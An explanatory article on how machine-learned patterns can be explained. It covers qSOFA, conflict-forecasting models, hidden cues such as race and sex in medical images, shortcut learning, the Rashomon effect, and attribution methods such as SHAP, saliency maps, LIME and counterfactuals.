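# Explaining machine-learned patterns to the people who rely on them, and combining model output with human analysis

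## What does it mean to explain a pattern that a machine has learned?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from written rules. Its developers supply many past cases with their outcomes, and a procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs come close to those outcomes. Hospitals, courts, weather services and intelligence agencies use such models to estimate things they cannot yet observe. A *learned pattern* is a regularity in data that a model has picked up in training and uses to produce its output. The people who rely on the output often cannot see or name the pattern. An *explanation* is an account, in terms a person can follow, of what in the input led the model to its output. Researchers disagree about how far such explanations are possible for the most capable models, and about how much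 people need them, since a person can sometimes check an output without one.

### How a model comes to hold a pattern

Some learned patterns would fit on an index card. Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, wanted a score that a clinician could work out at the bedside for a patient with a suspected infection. (Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure brought on by the body's own response to an infection.) They took 74,453 hospital records and found, for each measurement, the cut-off that best separated patients who died in hospital from patients who survived. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

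log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Here p is the probability of death, the x's are the variables and the b's are the weights learned in training. Seymour and colleagues added variables one at a time and kept a variable only if it improved the prediction by more than a penalty for lengthening the model. Three remained: systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, 22 or more breaths a minute, and an altered mental state. They then replaced the fitted weights with one point for each sign, accepting some loss of accuracy for simplicity. Patients who scored two or three points on the result, known as qSOFA, died in hospital 3 to 14 times as often as those with lower scores, depending on their baseline risk. A qSOFA score of 2 needs no separate explanation, because it means that the patient has two of the three signs.

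A neural network also consists of weighted sums, but it stacks them in layers. Each unit in the first layer adds up the inputs using its own set of weights and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list of numbers, called an *activation*, becomes the input to the next layer. Training usually starts with random weights, compares the output with the known outcome, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all those changes, and repeats the cycle many times. A single layer that links 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units has a million weights.

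Anyone who has a neural network's file can print all its weights. But a weight deep in the network multiplies a number that already mixes many of the inputs, and its effect on the output depends on all the layers after it, so no phrase like "one point for low blood pressure" describes what it does.

Forecasters of political violence use both simple statistical models and neural networks. In *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) estimate a country's chance of a coup, civil war, mass killing or similar breakdown. They use a logistic regression on three variables: the country's type of government, its infant mortality and the number of years since its last such event. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a neural network that uses only records of where and when past violence occurred. HydraNet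 had higher average precision than VIEWS, an established early-warning system, on all three kinds of violence compared, meaning that it was better at ranking places where violence followed above places where it did not. The history of violence evidently contains patterns that are useful for forecasting, but a reader can't identify them from HydraNet's weights.

### One forecast and four questions

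Suppose a neural network gives a 30% chance of unrest in a district next month, and the analyst who covers the district also has reports from local contacts. This arrangement is ordinary. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) has described how developers offer instability models to analysts as a supplement to their traditional analysis. The analyst's question "why 30%?" could mean at least four things.

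- *What did the model detect?* Perhaps the number came from a run of small protests in neighbouring districts. This is a question about the model's calculation.
- *Is it real?* The regularity may hold in new cases, or it may be an accident of the training data, or a shortcut (a pattern that predicts well in the training data for a reason unrelated to the thing of interest).
- *Why does it hold in the world?* Protest may spread from one district to the next, or a rise in food prices may be driving all of it.
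- *Should anyone act on it?* That depends on what a response would cost, on what a mistake would cost, and on what the contacts say.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In a real case from Baillie and colleagues, a two-year model put the Central African Republic's risk of instability in 2002 at 30%, and the country did become unstable within the two years. It is easy to establish what the model's estimate depended on. When they removed the type of government from the model, the estimate fell to 11%. When they kept it but changed the country's entry from "factional democracy" (polarised blocs, often with intimidation and mass protest) to "democracy", the estimate fell to 3%. Changing that one entry reduced the odds by a factor of about 14. The 3% estimate still involves some guesswork, because the training data held no close match for a full democracy with the country's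 other characteristics, and the interval around the estimate runs from 1% to 14%.

To test whether the pattern is real, the model was run on the years 2000 to 2015, which had not been used to build it. Its accuracy dropped, though within the expected range, and it tended to predict too many crises among the countries it ranked as most at risk, a group that includes countries with a 30% forecast.

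They are mostly cautious about why the pattern holds. They make no causal claim for infant mortality and suspect that it stands in for how well a society meets basic needs. They are less careful about the type of government. They conclude from the model's lower figure for a partly democratic Côte d'Ivoire that encouraging some democracy there would be advantageous, which treats a fact about the model's arithmetic as advice about the country. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns of this mistake when she notes that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

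### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model can be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often confused. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model uses, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Suppose the unrest forecast comes with a sentence about a quarrel over water rights, written by a second program that learned from analysts' past write-ups. The sentence may read well and agree with what the contacts say, even though the forecast came from a count of earlier incidents. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation describes what the model actually used. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such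 a setting.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its answer, but an unfaithful explanation can still help people. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but they learn nothing from them about how the system reached those answers. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't measure faithfulness either, because they would already need to understand the model to recognise a faithful explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness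 as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be perfectly faithful and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

A machine-learned pattern can be explained in two ways. A *post hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied to an opaque model after training. An *inherently interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Rudin's example of an interpretable model consists entirely of a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS extracted from Florida court data. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

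Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation can also match the model's predictions but be wrong about how the model makes them. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history, without using race. Both factors correlate with race in the data she discusses, so a second model that used race could reproduce many of the predictions and wrongly suggest that the first model depends on race.

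Jacovi and Goldberg accept the distinction but think a claim that a model is interpretable by design should be verified. Researchers had regarded attention, a component of language models that weights some words more heavily than others, as interpretable by design, until later experiments cast doubt on whether those weights show what drives the output. The claim is easy to verify for a list of three rules, but it needs evidence for larger models.

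Understanding a model is also different from *checking* it, which means establishing whether its output is right, whether or not anyone knows how the model reached it. An analyst could collect a few hundred past forecasts of 30% and count how often unrest followed. If it followed about three times in ten, the forecasts have passed a check that required no explanation of the model. One quiet month in one district would not show whether the forecasts were right. A model can also be easy to understand but inaccurate. qSOFA is easy to understand, but *qSOFA is a Poor Predictor of Short-Term Mortality in All Patients*, a systematic review, found a median score of 0.68 across 27 studies, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of those who died above those who lived. Seymour and colleagues had reported 0.81 for patients outside intensive care.

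### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguished three reasons why people cannot tell how a model works. The first is secrecy. COMPAS, a risk score widely used in American courts, is a trade secret, though Rudin notes that according to its documentation it would be quite interpretable if its owner published it. The second is the reader's lack of training. The statistics behind qSOFA are in print, but few patients could follow them. The third is scale, because some calculations are too large for even an expert with the code, the data and every weight to follow. These problems have different remedies. A court could order COMPAS's owner to publish it, and a statistics course or a good intermediary would help the patient, but neither remedy would do much for someone looking at a million weights.

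The philosopher Paul Humphreys had already defined the problem of scale for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). He calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know them all. Opacity therefore depends on the person, so the same model can be opaque to a judge and clear to its developer. He argues that most simulations are essentially opaque to every human being because they involve too many steps, carried out too fast, for any person or group to go through. People then have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a difficulty he calls the anthropocentric predicament.

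Other philosophers have objected to the definition. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers it too narrow. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to attributing opacity to the person's limitations, whether of skill or of nature, and argues that some of the opacity of simulations and machine learning has other sources.

### What analysts want explanations for

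*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) draws on the psychology of explanation to list what people use explanations for: learning, testing whether the explainer has understood, correcting the explainer, assigning blame, and justifying or persuading. These uses cover most of what an analyst wants from a model's explanation.

The most obvious use of an explanation is to catch errors. If the 30% rests on a duplicated incident report, the analyst can discard it. An explanation might therefore reduce both *overreliance*, which is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance*, which is rejecting it when it is right. But it can also make overreliance more likely. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) reviews studies in which explanations raised people's trust in a system without adding meaningful information. It also notes that people under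 heavy workload cannot absorb a long explanation, so they depend on a display of what the system is doing. Explanations mainly help them predict its behaviour later.

Analysts also have to answer for their decisions. An official who moves police into a district because of a forecast will have to give reasons to a superior, to the people who live there, and perhaps to a court. Baillie and colleagues built their model around this need because they believe policymakers will not act on forecasts they cannot understand. A plausible explanation is enough to persuade policymakers, but it must also be faithful to the model if people are to be held to account for using the forecast.

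Another reason to explain a pattern is to learn from it. If a model has found a regularity that experts missed, an explanation could turn it into knowledge that people can use without the model and test in other ways.

The psychological list leaves out combining the output with other evidence, a use that matters a great deal to intelligence analysts. Much of their work is *qualitative analysis*, judgement from reports, context, sources and reasons that nobody has expressed as numbers. To add such evidence to a forecast, they need to know what the forecast already includes. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, which does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges have to add that factor themselves, and she suspects that many do not know it is missing. The analyst in the unrest example has the same difficulty with the contacts' reports, because they may describe the same protests that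 produced the 30%.

People usually combine model output with human analysis because they expect a better result, and "better" needs a baseline. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses two. *Augmentation* means that the human and the model together do better than the human alone. *Synergy*, which many papers call complementarity, means that they do better than either alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, keeps both definitions for generative AI, which produces text and images. Augmentation is a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety requires a person to make the decision. Elsewhere, only synergy justifies the combination on performance grounds, because otherwise one could use whichever of the two is better alone. If the analyst alone judges 60 districts in 100 correctly, the model alone 75, and the two together 70, the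 combination achieves augmentation but not synergy, because it does better than the analyst but worse than the model.

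## Why are some learned patterns hard to put into words?

People may be able to describe a pattern learned by a neural network even though the network's calculation is too long for anyone to follow, just as a meteorologist can describe a cold front without following every molecule of air. Researchers have found four other obstacles to describing a pattern: the evidence may consist of many weak cues, people may be unable to see the evidence, it may come from somewhere nobody thought to look, or several models with different patterns may fit the data equally well.

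### Many weak cues

Radiologists do not learn to tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and most assume it is almost impossible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to do it. They used patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social rather than biological category. Their three main collections of chest X-rays came from about 53,000, 65,000 and 91,000 patients. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. This is the same 0.5-to-1 scale as in the qSOFA results. Their main networks scored 0.97 to 0.99 on new images from the collection they were trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on images from the other collections.

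Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, asked three radiologists to judge race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did barely better than guessing, while a simple formula applied to the activations of a general X-ray model, which was trained without race labels, reached an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cue the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, left the AUC at 0.96 in one collection. When the researchers cut the images into nine squares, the networks usually did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. The researchers also filtered out the coarse structure until the radiologists on the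 team could not tell that they were looking at an X-ray, and the networks still performed well. The researchers could not isolate any feature that explained the result.

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) found part of the explanation for how models identify race from x-rays. They gave a model only the number of pixels of each shade of grey in an image, and its best AUC was 0.77. On average, images of Black patients had more pixels in a range of dark greys and fewer in a range of light ones. Differences in equipment do not seem to account for the rest of the models' performance, because networks given the full images reached an AUC of 0.99 even when they held the scanner model, voltage and exposure constant.

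Studies of other kinds of scan have found different answers. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found that in magnetic resonance images of the heart, the cues to race lay mostly in the fat under the skin and in imaging artefacts. Removing the heart from the images barely worsened the prediction. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reported that predictions of race were weaker, did not carry over well to another institution, and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups.

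A newer approach uses language models to propose descriptions of such patterns. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares two sets of X-rays. It drafts descriptions of possible differences from small samples, then scores each by how much better it matches one set than the other. On 57 pairs of sets with a known difference, its top-ranked description was right 47% of the time, and 23% on the hardest pairs. Shen and colleagues then applied it to images that a race classifier had confidently sorted as White or Asian. Many of the differences it listed were procedural, such as the position of tubes and implanted ports, and they conclude that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction.

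That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The system describes how two sets of images differ, but Shen and colleagues did not test whether the classifier uses those differences. Their classifier was also right only about 75% of the time. And the position of a tube can hardly explain why almost any ninth of an X-ray was enough for the 2022 networks.

A model may also detect race without using it for diagnosis. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained networks to diagnose disease and then tried to predict race from the networks' activations. The AUC for predicting race was only 0.62 on X-rays from a different hospital. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered it to 0.59 and left diagnostic performance almost unchanged. On images from the original hospital, cropping did not affect race prediction.

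In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, which eye specialists had not known to be possible. To find where the information lay, the researchers trained smaller networks that also produced maps of the regions weighted most heavily. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but they did not show how the disc differs between men and women.

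Later researchers got lower scores and named some of the cues. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached 0.80 with images from routine care. A Japanese group instead started from measurements that eye doctors already had names for. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* recounts that a formula using these measurements reached 0.78 in young adults. Women tended to have a more oval disc, more green and blue in the image, and one artery closer to the centre of vision.

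*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) linked more visible vessels beneath the retina to male sex, the reverse of what earlier research had suggested. Its expert panel suspected that a peculiarity of the dataset explained the result. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features used to predict sex as elusive.

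One reason may be that each difference is small. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) found several differences between male and female retinas, with effect sizes between 0.19 and 0.30, and concluded that the network combines many subtle ones. Some arithmetic shows how this can work. Suppose that the male and female averages on each cue lie d standard deviations apart, that each cue follows a bell curve, and that the k cues are independent. The best combination of them then has

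AUC = Φ(d√k / √2)

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. With d = 0.25, one cue gives an AUC of 0.57, ten give 0.71, and it takes about 113 to reach 0.97. Real cues are not independent, so the count is only illustrative. But a specialist who examined any one of these cues would see almost nothing, and a full description would be a list of more than a hundred slight tendencies with a weight for each.

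### Cues that people cannot see

People can also miss a single cue even when it is strong. The best-known evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. An altered photograph of a dog can look unchanged to a person while a classifier labels it a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the alterations contain real information about cats, though many researchers had regarded such errors as a malfunction.

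"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number computed from an image. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that E[y·f(x)] is greater than zero. It is robust if it stays useful even when an adversary makes the worst possible small change δ to each image, so that the average of the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) is also greater than zero. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robust.

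Their main experiment went as follows.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on labelled photographs.
2. They took each training photograph, say of a dog, picked another class at random, say cat, and adjusted the pixels slightly until the classifier's output was "cat". To a person, the picture still showed a dog.
3. They gave the altered picture the label "cat".
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels.
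5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

A person could learn nothing about cats from this training set, because the pictures labelled "cat" show dogs, trucks and everything else. Yet the new classifier recognised ordinary cats well above chance. It must have learned this from the slight alterations, which therefore contained something that also occurs in ordinary photographs of cats. In another version, the new label depended on the old one, so every dog was labelled "cat", for example. The content a person could see then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new classifier still did better than chance on ordinary photographs.

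Later papers have narrowed the claim but not overturned it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would make them less alien than they seemed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the features lose most of their usefulness under other methods of training, which suggests that they suit one way of learning more than they reflect the world. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit predictive features, and so are evidence of a pattern in the data, from "adversarial bugs", which only exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights.

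The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can make predictions from patterns that people do not perceive. It does not show how much a given medical or forecasting model depends on them. There is some evidence of such dependence in medicine. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes earlier work by the same team in which networks that diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from brain scans relied partly on cues to sex and race that nobody could see in the images.

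### Cues that have nothing to do with the subject

Some patterns are easy to state, but experts miss them because they are looking for signs of disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained on 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new ones from their training hospitals. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's images than in another's, so the hospital was a useful clue to the diagnosis.

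A made-up case shows why a good test score did not reveal this. Hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000 with only 10. A model detects only which hospital an image came from, and gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one. Its AUC on the pooled images is 0.78, although within either hospital it does no better than chance. Developers usually test on a random part of their data. That part contains the same two hospitals in the same proportions, so the shortcut works as well in the test as it did in training, even though the model would be useless at a third hospital.

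Many such models appeared in the early months of COVID-19. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. The networks did well on new images from the same dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in a dataset from a single region, but networks trained on one showed the same drop.

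*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that COVID-19 models still relied on the source of the data after the researchers had removed obvious cues by cropping the images to the lungs and avoiding large age differences between the groups. The researchers could only guess at the remaining cue. The sickest patients may have lain down for their X-rays while others stood, or a COVID-19 ward may have had its own machine, which left a recognisable trace. If the cue was the machine, people can describe the pattern briefly as "this image came from the COVID ward", even if nobody can say how the network detects the machine.

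Researchers now search for shortcuts more systematically. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each look for one specified kind of difference. The paper found that sharpness and contrast separated the COVID-19 images from the others in a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) offers tools for finding problems such as text annotations and patient positioning before training, and warns that adding data does not necessarily help. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) combines several kinds of detection in one toolkit. Such detectors can name a shortcut, but usually only if somebody already suspects it.

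Testing a model at another hospital is a good precaution, but the model can still pass if the same shortcut works there. For example, if very ill patients at both hospitals lie down for their X-rays, a model that detects posture will look accurate at both.

### Many models for the same data

So far the difficulty has been to describe the pattern in one model. But another model, trained on the same data and just as accurate, may use a different pattern. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect* in 2001, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. Rudin and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, define the *Rashomon set* as all the models of a given type that perform about as well as the best one. If L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the best model of that type, the set contains every f for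 which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is a small loss of accuracy that the user is willing to accept.

Two correlated variables are enough to produce the effect. Suppose that in the records used to forecast unrest, food and fuel prices have always risen by the same amount, and the number of incidents has been twice that amount. Any model of the form a × food + b × fuel fits the records perfectly as long as a + b = 2. All these models agree when both prices rise by 2 points. They disagree when the government subsidises fuel, so that food rises by 3 points and fuel by only 1.

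| Model | Forecast: food 2, fuel 2 | Forecast: food 3, fuel 1 | Correct explanation of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × food | 4 | 6 | Only food prices count |
| 2 × fuel | 4 | 2 | Only fuel prices count |
| food + fuel | 4 | 4 | Both count equally |
| 3 × food − fuel | 4 | 8 | Dearer fuel lowers the forecast |

Each explanation in the last column accurately describes its model, but we can't tell from the past records which, if any, explains the unrest. The real cause might be a drought or a falling currency that raised both prices. In practice, the two prices would not move exactly together, so the models would differ slightly in accuracy, but with noisy data the differences may be too small to decide between them.

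The effect shows up in ordinary datasets. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) took the ten best models on each of 81 datasets and ranked the variables by importance in each model. The same variable could rank differently across models. Breiman had suggested averaging many good models, but Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that there may be many equally good averages too.

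They propose reporting the range of a variable's importance across all the good models. In the example with the two prices, the range for food prices would include zero, correctly showing that the data cannot settle whether food prices matter. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that importance measures are unstable even for the whole Rashomon set, so it repeats the calculation on many resampled versions of the data. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) also considers influential variables that nobody recorded, like the drought.

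### Unnamed or indescribable?

When nobody can say what pattern a model has detected, the pattern may be *unnamed*, meaning that a short description exists but no one has found it yet. It may instead be *indescribable*, meaning that no description short enough for a person to use would capture it.

The case for calling these patterns "unnamed" is that people have managed to describe some of them. Specialists had no reason to look for sex differences in the retina until a network showed that they existed, and then they found several. The hospital shortcut can be stated in one sentence. A cue can also be described even if it is invisible or spread across an whole image. People can't see ultraviolet markings on flowers but can easily describe them with the right camera, and "too dark" describes a whole photograph. The grey-level counts of Burns and colleagues involve every part of the X-ray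 and still have a fairly simple description.

Some learned patterns may have no short description, because there are far more possible rules than short texts. Twenty yes-or-no cues can occur in 1,048,576 combinations, and a rule has to give a yes-or-no answer for each, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules. A text of 1,000 characters, with 100 symbols to choose from, can take only about 2 to the power of 6,644 forms, so almost all possible rules have no description of that length. Trained models may still have short descriptions, since training does not pick rules at random and simple rules may fit the world better, but nobody can assume that they do. The retinal arithmetic gives a more concrete reason for doubt. If a prediction depends on a hundred slight tendencies, leaving most of them out to shorten the description also loses most of the accuracy.

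Researchers can estimate how much of a pattern existing terms capture by building a model from named quantities alone and comparing its performance with the network's. For predicting sex from retinal photographs, the simpler model scores 0.78 and the network 0.97. For predicting race from chest X-rays, the scores are 0.77 and 0.99, if shades of grey count as named quantities. The retinal scores come from different groups of patients, so that gap is only approximate. If a new measurement closes part of a gap, that part could be described but had not yet been named. Any gap that remains is only weak evidence of something indescribable, because the right measurement may still be missing. The evidence does not show how much of either gap is indescribable.

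Rudin and colleagues report that noisy data tend to produce large Rashomon sets (sets of models that perform about equally well), and that large sets tend to include models that are both simple and accurate. For some purposes, a forecaster with noisy records might therefore replace an opaque model with a simple one that performs about as well. The original model's pattern would remain undescribed, but the forecaster would no longer depend on it.

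## Do explanation methods report what a predictive model really uses?

A forecaster who has to keep an opaque model can run a second program on it to get a post hoc explanation. Most such programs perform *feature attribution*, which assigns each part of the input, or feature, a number for its share in the output. A feature can be an entry in a hospital record (such as age or asthma), a pixel or patch in a photograph, or a word in a text. The numbers do not always reflect what the model uses, and even correct ones are easy to misread.

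### Sharing out a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, now one of the most common attribution methods. It adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for dividing a jointly earned gain among the people who earned it. In SHAP, features take the place of people, and the gain is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. The share of feature i is

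φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The result is the average change in expected output when i is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added.

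Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk from two factors, A and B. The risk is 0.10 with neither factor, 0.30 with A only, 0.20 with B only and 0.80 with both. For a patient with both, each factor's share of the rise from 0.10 to 0.80 is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. A adds 0.20 when it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.30) and 0.60 when it comes second (from 0.20 to 0.80), so its share is 0.40. B adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, so its share is 0.30. The shares add up to 0.70, the whole rise.

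However, A alone adds only 0.20 and B alone only 0.10. The remaining 0.40 appears only when a patient has both factors, and the formula splits it equally between them. A doctor who sees "A 0.40, B 0.30" cannot tell this model from one in which A always adds 0.40 and B always adds 0.30.

| Model | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors work together | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
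| Factors work separately | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

If B goes away, the estimate falls by 0.50 in the first model and by 0.30 in the second.

Lundberg and Lee defend the formula by arguing that no other way of dividing the output among the features has three properties they consider desirable. The shares add up to the output, an absent feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features. But the proof depends on a rule for what the model would output if a feature were missing. Most models cannot run with a blank entry, so someone has to choose that rule.

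The way a method calculates the output for missing features can change which features get credit. The earlier model of unrest uses only food prices (2 × food), but in its records food and fuel prices always rise together. If both usually rise by 1 point and this month rose by 2, the output is 4 instead of the usual 2. Lundberg and Lee define the missing-feature output as the expected output given the known features. Under that definition, knowing that fuel rose by 2 implies that food did too, so the expected output is 4. Fuel then gets half the credit for the increase, although the model never uses it. In practice, programs often treat the features as independent, which gives fuel nothing and food the full 2 points. That matches the model's calculation, but it requires running the model on combinations of prices that have never occurred.

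Calculating the shares exactly is also impractical for most models, since 46 features can form about 70 trillion groups. Lundberg and Lee's program therefore runs the model on a sample of the groups and estimates the shares by regression.

### Saliency maps

For images, researchers often use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the score that a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes gave to one class, such as "dog", and worked backwards through the layers to find how fast that score would change with each pixel. Training uses the same backward calculation but then adjusts the weights, which here stay fixed. For each pixel, they ignored the sign and kept the largest value among the three colour channels. They displayed the results as a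 picture, called a *saliency map*, in which the brightest pixels have the most influence on the score.

The bright areas of the maps tended to fall on the object, even though the network had learned only from class labels, not from the objects' positions. When the researchers used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public contest, their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

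A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Suppose a risk estimate rises with blood pressure and then levels off. For a patient whose blood pressure is well past that point, the gradient is zero, even if blood pressure accounts for most of the estimate. A later method, Integrated Gradients, addresses this by moving in small steps from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input and adding up the gradients along the way.

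A map also doesn't show how the network uses the region it highlights. Rudin gives the example of a husky photograph whose evidence maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. She criticises publishing only the map for the correct class, because readers then take it as support for that answer even though it would look the same for any other.

### Local surrogate models

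Another approach is to imitate the model near a single case with a formula simple enough to read. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents a version called LIME.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed. For images, "removed" means greyed out.
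3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the recorded outputs. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into "atheism" and "Christianity" and was right on 94% of new posts from the same collection. LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the posts' headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation showed that the classifier had learned a shortcut, which its test score did not reveal.

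The method can only explain a prediction in terms of the parts it starts with. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no list of image patches can explain why a model classifies sepia photographs as "retro". They also warn that a weighted sum may fit the model badly if the model behaves in a complicated way even close to the case being explained.

*LIMEtree* (2020) adds two practical objections. The first is that the copies are random, so a second run may give a different explanation, and fixing the random numbers only creates an illusion of stability. The second concerns a well-known example from the LIME paper, in which a classifier appeared to rely on the snow behind a husky. Replacing a patch of snow with its average colour leaves an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so the program has removed nothing and the weight it calculates for snow means little.

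### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the bank would have approved the loan at £45,000. To produce such a statement, one chooses the desired output y′ and a measure of distance d between inputs, then searches for the input x′ that

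makes d(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to f(x′) = y′

where x is the applicant's real record and f is the model. The explanation is the difference between x and x′. The changes to the Central African Republic's entry in the instability model were counterfactuals of this sort, though the researchers chose them by hand.

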